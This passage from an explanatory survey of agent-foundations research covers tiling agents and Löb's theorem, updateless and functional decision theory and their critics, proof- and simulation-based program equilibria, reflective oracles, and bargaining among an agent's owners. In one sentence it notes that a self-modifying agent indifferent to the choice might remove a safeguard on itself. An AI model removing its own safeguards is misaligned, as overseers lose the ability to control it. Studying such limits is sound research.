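One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus axioms stating that everything $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ be $T_1$ plus the same axioms about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_5$ can prove that whatever $T_4$ proves is true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the two theories are different. The agent can therefore approve a successor that uses $T_4$.

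A successor that uses $T_4$ can approve only one that uses $T_3$. After five handovers from $T_5$, the current agent uses $T_0$ and can't approve any successor by this argument. A designer can start from a much higher number but still has to limit the number of handovers in advance. Also, each successor can prove less than the agent that built it. For instance, $T_5$ proves that $T_4$ is free of contradictions, which $T_4$ can't prove if it is consistent. A successor may therefore refuse a useful action that its predecessor would have approved, even if the successor thinks much faster.

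### A program that accepts its own copy

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) uses a toy problem to show a way to keep the same theory throughout. A program is either offered chocolate, or shown another program's code and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. Its designer wants every program in every chain of successors to take the chocolate. A program that refuses all successors would be safe but useless, so the designer also wants the program to accept a broad range of them.

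Call a program $X$ good if every program in every chain of accepted successors that starts with $X$ takes the chocolate. This amounts to requiring that $X$ takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The natural design is a program $B$ that always takes the chocolate and accepts $Y$ exactly when $T$ proves that $Y$ is good. Then

$$\text{good}(B)\;\leftrightarrow\;\forall Y\,\big(\Box\,\text{good}(Y)\to\text{good}(Y)\big)$$

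Suppose $T$ could prove that $B$ is good. Let $Y$ be a program that refuses chocolate. $Y$ clearly isn't good, so the right-hand side becomes the claim that $T$ never proves a falsehood. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this about itself only if $T$ is inconsistent. So $B$ can't prove that it is good, and it rejects its own copy.

Payor changes what a program must prove. In the new definition, a successor need not be good, but there has to be a proof that it meets the same standard:

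$$\text{good}^*(X)\;\leftrightarrow\;X\text{ takes the chocolate, and }\forall Y\,\big(X\text{ accepts }Y\to\Box\,\text{good}^*(Y)\big)$$

The definition refers to itself, but only inside a statement about provability, and logicians have a standard method for constructing such definitions. Now let $B^*$ take the chocolate and accept $Y$ exactly when $T$ proves $\text{good}^*(Y)$. For this program, the condition on successors reads

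$$\forall Y\,\big(\Box\,\text{good}^*(Y)\to\Box\,\text{good}^*(Y)\big)$$

which is trivially true. $T$ therefore proves that $B^*$ meets the standard, and $B^*$ accepts its own copy. It also accepts the original $B$ and every successor that $B$ would have accepted.

The standard guarantees chocolate only if $T$'s proofs can be trusted. Someone outside the system who believes that $T$ proves only truths can follow the chain of successors step by step. $B^*$ takes the chocolate and accepts $Y$ only if $T$ proves that $Y$ meets the standard. Since that proof is correct, $Y$ also takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only with the same kind of proof. $B^*$ can't reason this way because it can't prove that $T$'s proofs are correct. The result lets $B^*$ approve a successor without believing that $T$ proves only truths, but the designer still needs that belief to know that the chain is safe.

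The method is also fragile, as Payor acknowledges. A program that accepts $Y$ when it finds a proof that a proof of $\text{good}^*(Y)$ exists is as safe as $B^*$, if $T$ proves only truths. But to accept this program, $B^*$ would have to prove that whenever $T$ proves that such a proof exists, one does, and Löb's theorem blocks this as before. The method works because its standard has one extra layer of proof, which fits a successor that searches for proofs in the same way as its predecessor. Most useful successors would differ from their predecessors more than this program differs from $B^*$.

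### Trust based on expected utility

An agent that acts on probabilities doesn't need a proof before it acts. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that any such agent would tile. Demski and colleagues sketch proofs for agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which the programmer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything.

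In the usual example, a being that can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the being asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the being gives the agent 100 dollars, provided that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 45 dollars on average. An agent that updates its beliefs after seeing heads has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses. Given the chance before the toss, it would modify itself to pay, so it doesn't trust its later self and its design doesn't tile. A UDT agent pays without modifying itself.

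UDT 1.1, one of the two versions of UDT, chooses its entire policy at once, which makes tiling almost immediate. This holds if the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour. A fair world excludes, for example, a buyer who inspects the agent's circuits and pays only if they have really been altered. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it. But an agent that has already chosen all its future actions isn't trusting anyone, so the result doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle.

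UDT 1.0 instead settles one action at a time, as each observation $o$ comes up:

$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_p[\,u\mid\pi^*(o)=a\,]$$

where $p$ is the agent's prior. This leaves future actions open, but the agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets 10 dollars for green both times, 5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. When someone tells it that this is its second turn, it will press red if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it pressed red before. An agent that expects to fall into this trap has a reason to modify itself, so a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to rule such cases out.

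The main theorem of Demski and colleagues makes five assumptions:

- A self-modification fixes the agent's action in exactly one other situation, and that action isn't itself a self-modification.
- A self-modification has the same expected utility as an action that looks identical from outside, given that the agent would take the fixed action anyway.
- The agent values "I will take whichever action belongs to the best combination" at least as highly as the best combination itself.
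- The action that looks best in the other situation on its own also belongs to the best combination.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which actions this will lead to.

The proof compares a self-modification $m$ with the best ordinary action. Let $\hat m$ be the ordinary action that looks like $m$, and let $a'$ be the action that $m$ would fix in the other situation. Then

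$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[u\mid m]&=\mathbb{E}[u\mid\hat m,\,a']\\&\le\max_{a,\,b}\mathbb{E}[u\mid a,\,b]\\&\le\max_a\mathbb{E}[u\mid a,\ \text{the other action is from the best combination}]\\&=\max_a\mathbb{E}[u\mid a,\ \text{UDT 1.0 picks the other action}]\\&=\max_a\mathbb{E}[u\mid a]\end{aligned}$$

where $a$ ranges over ordinary actions now and $b$ over actions in the other situation. The first line uses the second assumption. The next holds because no particular pair of actions can beat the best pair. The last three lines use the third, fourth and fifth assumptions in turn. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, and it reaches this conclusion by reasoning about how it chooses, without predicting what it will choose.

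The theorem depends heavily on the third assumption, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Suppose a chess program estimates a 70 per cent chance of winning if it commits now to a certain move for tomorrow, but only 60 per cent if it waits until tomorrow to choose, because it might miscalculate. It would then prefer to commit now. Any real agent has limited time to think and would often be in this position, so the theorem describes an agent much surer of its own future competence than it could reasonably be.

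*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken this assumption. The proof uses it only once, so if the agent undervalues its future choice by at most $\epsilon$, self-modification can look better by at most $\epsilon$. The paper then claims that, under further assumptions, the average error shrinks to zero as a learning agent faces the same choices repeatedly. Even if that is right, large errors can still occur occasionally, and a single one could lead the agent to alter itself permanently.

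The theorem also rules out only a strict preference, so an agent that is indifferent between leaving itself alone and removing a safeguard might do either. Tiling preserves whatever goals an agent starts with, so a paperclip maximiser that tiles will keep maximising paperclips.

Demski and colleagues expect that some limit on self-modification will remain even in better theorems, because an agent that changes itself forever never observes all the consequences. They want to replace their ideal reasoner with one based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with further computation. This is difficult because UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Demski has since proposed to study trust between agents that do update their beliefs. In this project, described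 in MATS's *Abram Demski*, one logical inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and another represents the progress of AI. The problem is to determine when the first should trust the second.

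## Cooperation between agents whose goals differ

Two agents that act only for themselves can still gain by working together, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the version below, the first player's payoff comes first.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2. If one player cooperates with probability $p$ and the other independently cooperates with probability $q$, the first player's average payoff is $1+2q-p$.

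### Three ways to reason about a copy

Suppose the other player is an exact copy in a separate room, and both players know that they reason in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use this case to compare three decision theories. All three tell an agent to take the action with the highest expected utility, but they differ in how the agent should imagine taking each action:

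| Theory | What the agent maximises | Payoff it expects from cooperating | Payoff it expects from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (CDT) | $\mathbb{E}[u\mid \text{do}(\text{act}=a)]$ | $2q$ | $1+2q$ |
| Evidential (EDT) | $\mathbb{E}[u\mid \text{act}=a]$ | 2 | 1 |
| Functional (FDT) | $\mathbb{E}[u\mid \text{do}(f=a)]$ | 2 | 1 |

A CDT agent evaluates an action by changing it in its model of the world, along with everything the action causes, and holding the rest fixed, an operation written "do". The agent can't affect its copy in the other room, so the probability $q$ that the copy cooperates is the same for both actions. Defecting is therefore better by 1 whatever $q$ is. The copy reasons identically, so both defect and each gets 1.

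An EDT agent treats its own action as evidence of what its copy will do, so it expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates.

An FDT agent also cooperates, but for a different reason. It treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure that both players are running, much as two calculators can run the same addition. When it considers a different output, it therefore assumes that both players' moves change.

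A defender of causal decision theory (CDT) can object that the cooperator has given up a point, since she would have got 3 by defecting while her copy cooperated. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this outcome was impossible, because the same procedure would have had to give two different answers to the same question. In their view, the objection only restates how CDT agents imagine their options.

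Cooperating can be the better choice even if the copy is imperfect. If the copy makes the same move with probability $m$, cooperating is worth $2m$ and defecting $3-2m$, so cooperating is better when $m$ is above 3/4. In the question that Soares and Fallenstein raised, the copy matches 98 per cent of the time, so cooperating is worth 1.96 and defecting 1.04.

For an FDT agent, this calculation applies only if the moves match because the two players run similar procedures. An EDT agent applies it regardless of why they match, and Yudkowsky and Soares show how someone could exploit this. An honest blackmailer who can perfectly predict a woman's choices finds out whether her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. He writes to her if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 when she reads the letter, or she has termites and won't pay.

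If she follows EDT, she pays, because people who pay after reading such a letter have no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse. Paying doesn't get rid of termites, and a woman who would pay has them just as often as one who would refuse. She also loses 1,000 dollars whenever her house has none.

FDT requires an agent to consider what would follow if its procedure gave a different output, but nobody has a satisfactory account of this. If the procedure cooperates, "suppose it defects" is a mathematical falsehood, like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 don't add up to 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares assume the agent is given a graph that shows what depends on its procedure's output. They consider how an agent could work out this graph from experience to be perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The graph is obvious when the other agent is an exact copy, but not when it is a stranger who reasons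 somewhat similarly.

### Updateless choice

FDT and EDT also lead to different choices when an agent learns something before it acts. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to the city if he will pay her 1,000 dollars when they arrive. She can't force him to pay, but she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether he will. Dying would be as bad for him as losing 1,000,000 dollars.

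Once the hitchhiker is in the city, he gains nothing by paying the driver, so a CDT or EDT agent would keep the 1,000 dollars. If he is either kind of agent, the driver will almost certainly foresee this and leave him in the desert.

An updateless agent, like the UDT agent that pays after the coin lands heads, follows the rule that would have been best before the driver made up her mind. If his rule is to pay, he loses on average

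$$0.99\times1{,}000+0.01\times1{,}000{,}000=10{,}990$$

dollars. If his rule is to keep the money, he loses 990,000. He therefore pays, even though he is already safe. FDT gives the same answer. An FDT agent doesn't use its observation to rule out the desert. It asks what its procedure should output when given the observation "I am in the city", and the driver's decision depends on that output.

The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma if one player moves first after predicting how the other will respond. A second player who sees the first cooperate would get 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. But players who would defect at that point seldom see the first player cooperate, and usually get 1.

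In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver will rescue an agent stranded in the desert only if he predicts that it will pay him once they reach the city. An agent that follows causal decision theory would bind itself to pay if it could do so before meeting the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a good decision theory shouldn't advise an agent to replace that theory.

### Objections to functional decision theory

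The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that updateless choice can lead to absurd results. In his best-known example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that the agent can see and that will kill it if it takes that box, while the right box is safe but costs 100 dollars. A predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that the agent would take the right box. If it had predicted the left box, it would not have put a bomb there. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) takes the left box and dies.

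FDT evaluates policies from the standpoint of an agent before the prediction. A policy of taking the left box kills the agent once in $10^{24}$ cases, while a policy of taking the right box costs it 100 dollars nearly every time. By this measure, the left box is better unless the agent values its life at more than $10^{26}$ dollars. MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, objects that FDT violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each option will bring should take the best one.

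Defenders can reply that the hitchhiker also violates this principle if he pays. Once in the city, he is certain that paying will leave him 1,000 dollars poorer, yet many people think he should pay. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that critics overlook the dependence between the agent and its predictor. If the predictor has in effect run the agent's decision procedure, the agent can't treat the prediction as fixed before it has decided.

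A critic can accept that it is better to be the kind of person who pays the driver and still insist that paying is irrational once one is in the city. The disagreement is then about whether to judge a choice from before or after the agent's observations. The earlier standpoint is natural for a designer who fixes an agent's policy before anyone predicts its behaviour. Even a designer who follows CDT would build the agent to pay, because her design causes the driver's prediction. But Yudkowsky and Soares also think that paying is rational for the man in the city, and the example of the bomb makes that hard to accept.

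In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed a paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a journal, explains why he thinks the theory is wrong. In one of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man might never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children. A man who followed causal decision theory would have none and be happier.

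Schwarz's example is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares because they recommend FDT on the grounds that its followers get more of what they want. They can reply that Schwarz compares only people who were born. If we also count the chance of never existing, the FDT agent does better by his own values. But this reply requires the man to treat his existence as an open question when he chooses, although he can hardly doubt it.

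MacAskill also objects that FDT is deeply indeterminate, because it depends on whether two physical systems are computing the same function, and there may be no definite answer. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma and are identical except that one prints 1 to cooperate and the other prints 0. Whether they compute the same function depends on how someone reads the output. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a general method for settling such questions as a technical difficulty, and point out that people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them. But the difficulty is serious for someone who wants to build an FDT agent, since she would need to supply the method.

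### Programs that read each other's code

Another approach to cooperation works even for players who follow causal decision theory (CDT). Each player submits a program to play on her behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. A player's choice of program therefore affects what the other program does, which gives her a causal reason to choose one that the other will cooperate with.

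In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could gain by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1.

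Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can give players any set of average payoffs they could achieve by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least what she could guarantee herself if the others tried to minimise her payoff. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting. The payoffs can be unequal. For example, if one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 per cent of the time, they average 1.2 and 2.4 respectively. Choosing among the possible results is a bargaining problem.

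Cooperation is fragile when programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch points out that even a changed comment, which has no effect on what the program does, makes two such programs defect against each other. If each program instead runs the other to see what it will do, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever moves.

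### Why two FairBots cooperate

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) solve this problem with proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the ordinary axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

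It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do. If both cooperate, each has done what its code requires, and the same seems true if both defect. But Löb's theorem settles the matter. Let $A$ be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and $B$ the statement that the second cooperates with the first. As before, $\Box$ means "there is a proof that". Arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

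1. $\Box B\to A$ and $\Box A\to B$, because this is how FairBot's code works.
2. $(\Box A\wedge\Box B)\to(A\wedge B)$, which combines the two halves of line 1.
3. $\Box(A\wedge B)\to(\Box A\wedge\Box B)$, because a proof that both cooperate gives a proof that each does.
4. $\Box(A\wedge B)\to(A\wedge B)$, from lines 3 and 2.
5. $A\wedge B$, by Löb's theorem, because line 4 has the form $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$.

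There is therefore a proof that both programs cooperate, and each FairBot finds it and cooperates. Löb's theorem guarantees this result, and it is the same theorem that prevented a cautious agent from approving its successor.

The result depends on FairBot looking for a proof of cooperation. Two programs defect against each other if each cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, although this policy sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof is the same argument with "cooperates" replaced by "defects" in all five lines.

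The proof doesn't require the two programs to have the same code, so FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. They can also use different axioms, as long as both sets include a common core strong enough for the proof. Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. A player who faces FairBot can get 3 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which never happens, so she can't do better than 2.

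### What PrudentBot repairs

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, so it gets a payoff of 2 when it could safely have defected and gotten 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious flaw. They compare FairBot to someone with a cold who goes out and infects his friends to repay the virus for not making him sicker. He has no reason to repay the virus, because its behavior doesn't depend on what he would do.

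Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. The proof must use ordinary arithmetic.
- The opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The proof may also assume that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it contains no contradiction.

The second condition excludes CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. PrudentBot needs the extra assumption, that arithmetic is consistent, to prove that FairBot meets this condition. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if arithmetic contained a contradiction, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and a consistent arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. With the assumption, PrudentBot can prove the second condition for both FairBot and a copy of itself.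 Löb's theorem then applies as before, and PrudentBot cooperates with both.

The table shows what each program on the left gets against each opponent. CliqueBot is the program that cooperates only with identical code.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot has to consider how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues show that if a program considers only what is provable in arithmetic about its opponent's move against it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Once it is provable that the program cooperates with FairBot, it is also provable that FairBot cooperates in return, so the program cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

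PrudentBot does at least as well as the other two programs in every column of the table, but no program can be the best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot scores 1 against TrollBot, while CooperateBot scores 2. Barasz and colleagues expect such opponents to be rare in practice, but they have no formal definition of "best" that excludes them.

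### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described can search through proofs of any length, so it might never finish. A practical version would stop after checking every proof of up to $k$ symbols, and defect if none showed that its opponent cooperates. A proof of cooperation then has to be short enough for both programs to find, and it has to refer to their search limits.

Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs with a length limit $k$, provided $k$ is above a certain threshold. The proof must include $k$, but writing $k$ takes only about $\log k$ symbols, so the proof grows much more slowly than the limit and eventually fits within it. The argument also requires that when a program finds a proof, a second proof that the first exists is not too much longer. Two FairBots with large enough limits then cooperate, even if their limits differ.

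This removes the need for unlimited computation, but searching all proofs up to a useful length would still take far too long. An opponent may also be too hard to analyse. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

### Cooperation by simulation

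Running a program is often easier than proving something about it, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld found a simple way to prevent this. His program cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move.

If two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At every level, the simulated program has a probability $\varepsilon$ of cooperating without running another simulation. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, so every program above the last one cooperates too, including the original two. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, each program sets off an average of 19 nested simulations.

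A program that always defects can exploit the random cooperation. With probability $\varepsilon$ it gets 3, and otherwise it gets 1, for an average of

$$3\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)=1+2\varepsilon$$

A cooperator gets 2, so defection doesn't pay if $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Occasional defection doesn't pay either. If a program cooperates with probability $p$, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability $\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)p$. The opponent's average payoff is then

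$$1+2\big(\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)p\big)-p=1+2\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p$$

which rises with $p$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one half. The simulating program does pay a small price for being easy to run. Against a constant defector it gets an average of $1-\varepsilon$, while FairBot gets 1. Like FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

A simulating program and a proof-based one can also cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld shows in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Let $A$ be the statement that FairBot cooperates with the simulator, and $B$ the statement that the simulator is certain to cooperate with FairBot. FairBot cooperates if $B$ is provable, so $\Box B\to A$. The simulator either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so $A\to B$. Together these give $\Box B\to B$, so by Löb's theorem $B$ is true and provable, and FairBot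 cooperates. Players can therefore cooperate without first agreeing on which kind of program to submit.

### Which results simulation can reach

With three players, the simulations in Oesterheld's method can multiply without end. If each program simulates both of the others with probability $1-\varepsilon$, each simulation starts an average of $2-2\varepsilon$ new ones, which is more than one when $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

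A program could simulate just one of the others, chosen at random, but then it may be unable to determine whom to punish. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the second and third players can each give everyone 3 points by cooperating or take 8 for themselves by defecting. The first player can only move 3 points from one of them to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If the second player defects, the first and third can together reduce her payoff to 5, which is enough to deter her. But if she defects in the first player's simulation, she may be defecting unprovoked, or she may be punishing the third player for defecting in a deeper simulation.

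Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by having each program work out how deep the simulations will go before starting any. All the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, and each counts how many numbers come before the first one below $\varepsilon$. If the count is zero, the program makes an opening move. Otherwise, it simulates every program on shortened versions of the sequence. These have lower counts, so the simulations eventually end. The simulated moves form the history of an imaginary repeated game, starting from the opening moves, and the program responds to that history. A simulated program can't detect that it is being simulated, just as a player in a repeated game can't tell which round will be the last.

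With a shared source of randomness, these programs can reach any payoffs the players could achieve together, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could limit her to. This result nearly matches Tennenholtz's theorem and doesn't require the programs to have identical code.

Without shared randomness, the results that simulating programs can reach depend on the game. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some games these programs cannot reach every result that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, and nobody yet knows exactly which ones they can reach. But they can reach all of them, apart from borderline cases, when each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's move. The three-player example has this form. So does the prisoner's dilemma in this section, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Simulating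 programs can therefore reach every result in that game that gives both players more than 1, including the unequal split of 1.2 and 2.4.

All these results assume that each player can read the other's code and be sure that it is the code that will run. Barasz and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange the most artificial part of their model. People can't exchange code this way, and companies and governments can do so only loosely, through open rules and public commitments. Software can come closer, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that the "program" could be a written prompt for a language model.

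### Agents that have to learn about each other

Players who can't read each other's code may still learn to predict each other if they play many times. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with a prior over the strategies their opponents might use, update it as they play, and always choose what looks best. They proved that in an infinitely repeated game, such players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning it assigns positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

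This condition is hard to meet. Each player's strategy is a best response to her beliefs about the others. If she considers only a limited set of strategies, her best response may lie outside that set. An opponent who considers the same set will then assign her actual strategy a probability of zero. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who consider only the strategies in it.

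Kalai and Lehrer gave a small set of strategies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates up to a certain round and defects from then on, or cooperates forever, and all of them switch permanently to defection if anyone defects. If a player is sure that her opponent will cooperate through round 10 and defect in round 11, she does best to cooperate through round 9 and defect in round 10, provided that she cares enough about later rounds. Her response is also in the set. But a player who considers only these strategies could never learn to predict an opponent who, for example, forgives a single defection.

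The set of all computable strategies is much larger, but it fails because the best response to a mixture of these strategies generally isn't computable, which is also why AIXI can't model another AIXI.

Matching pennies shows another difficulty. If both players used deterministic strategies and learned to predict each other, whoever was about to lose would switch moves. Their strategies can be stable only if they randomise, but a player who picks whichever move looks best has no reason to randomise unless both moves look exactly equally good.

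### How reflective oracles supply the grain of truth

Reflective oracles, which let two AIXIs model each other, also solve this problem. A program can query the oracle about whether some program with the same oracle access will make a certain move with probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$, answers no if it is smaller, and may answer at random if it equals $p$.

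The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to show heads than tails, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program shows heads with probability exactly one half, and in that case a random answer is allowed.

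*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such an oracle to build the set of strategies that Kalai and Lehrer needed. The set contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including all the computable ones. Some programs run forever without choosing a move, but the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible moves, so every program defines a complete strategy.

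The proof that the set of strategies computable with the oracle contains its own best responses starts by listing all the programs that can use the oracle and combining their strategies into a mixture that gives each one some positive weight. A program can carry out this mixture with the oracle's help, so the mixture belongs to the set. If a player believes that her opponents follow the mixture, a program can estimate the value of each of her moves as accurately as necessary, but when moves are tied it might keep refining its estimates forever. It therefore uses the oracle to compare the moves. If one is better, the oracle identifies it, and if they are equal, any answer will do. A program with access to the oracle can thus compute the player's best response, so that response also belongs to the set.

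Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that players with these beliefs eventually play in a way that closely resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium, provided the game is known, computable and repeated forever. In matching pennies, if they care mainly about the current round, they eventually show heads about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues explain why this doesn't contradict earlier theorems that seemed to rule it out. One of those theorems assumes that every random strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart that only makes moves the random one is reasonably likely to make, but some random strategies in the new set have no such counterpart. Another theorem relies on adding small random amounts to the payoffs so that exact ties almost never occur, and the new model doesn't allow these additions.

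Wyeth and colleagues also cover players who don't know what game they are in, or even that other players exist. Always choosing what looks best can fail here, because a player may wrongly believe that exploring is too dangerous and never find out otherwise. The players instead use Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The probability that a player's strategy is within any chosen margin of the best response approaches 1 over time.

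No ordinary program can compute these strategies exactly. Some are "limit-computable", meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that get arbitrarily close to the exact strategy, but can never determine how close they are. The construction shows that mutual prediction is logically possible, but gives little indication of how well an agent with a fixed amount of time could do it.

An equilibrium also needn't be cooperative. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is always an equilibrium. Cooperation backed by the threat of permanent defection is one too if a player values each round at least half as much as the one before, because

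$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\ge 3+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{exactly when}\quad\gamma\ge\tfrac12$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight she gives to each round relative to the one before. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach, and their initial beliefs may decide it. Nor do these players reason like an FDT agent facing its copy. They treat the others' current moves as independent of their own, so in a single round they would defect.

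All the players must also use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they can differ in how they break ties and how they complete the strategies of programs that never finish. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general. They suggest it might be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind, which have some shared way of settling questions that reasoning alone leaves open.

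## One agent acting for several people

Several people can share a single agent. A couple may buy one household robot, or two states may build one AI system to avoid racing each other. If the owners want different things, the agent can't have the same preferences as all of them. Theorists therefore usually start by requiring only that the agent's policy be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for another.

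### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed what follows if the agent acts for the group as a rational individual would. He made three assumptions. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and so do the agent's. Everyone, including the agent, uses the same probabilities. And if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the agent is too. The agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the people's, apart from a constant:

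$$U=\sum_i w_i\,u_i$$

If the agent also sides with anyone who has a preference when nobody objects, the weights can all be positive.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a version of this result for policies. When the principals share the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the expected value of some weighted sum of their utilities. We can see why by plotting each policy as a point whose coordinates are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. The agent can choose between policies at random, so the points fill a convex region, with no dents in its edge. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

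The assumption about the agent's own preferences is open to dispute. Suppose two children want one concert ticket, and the weighted sum is the same whichever child gets it. Tossing a coin then has the same value too, because its value is the average of two equal numbers. Many parents would toss the coin because it gives both children a chance, but an agent that strictly prefers the toss violates the independence condition. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967.

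The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Doubling all of Alice's utilities changes none of her preferences, but it has the same effect as doubling her weight. Equal weights are therefore fair only if the utilities are already on a common scale.

### Nash bargaining

Five years before Harsanyi's theorem, the mathematician John Nash had proposed a rule that doesn't need a common scale. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each person gets if they fail to reach a deal. If these utilities are $d_A$ and $d_B$, the rule chooses the outcome that maximises

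$$(u_A-d_A)(u_B-d_B)$$

among the outcomes that leave neither person worse off than no deal. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same. Nash proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions. The outcome must be Pareto optimal, it must not depend on the units or zero points of the utilities, it must treat the two people alike when their situations are alike, and removing options that they would not have chosen must not change it.

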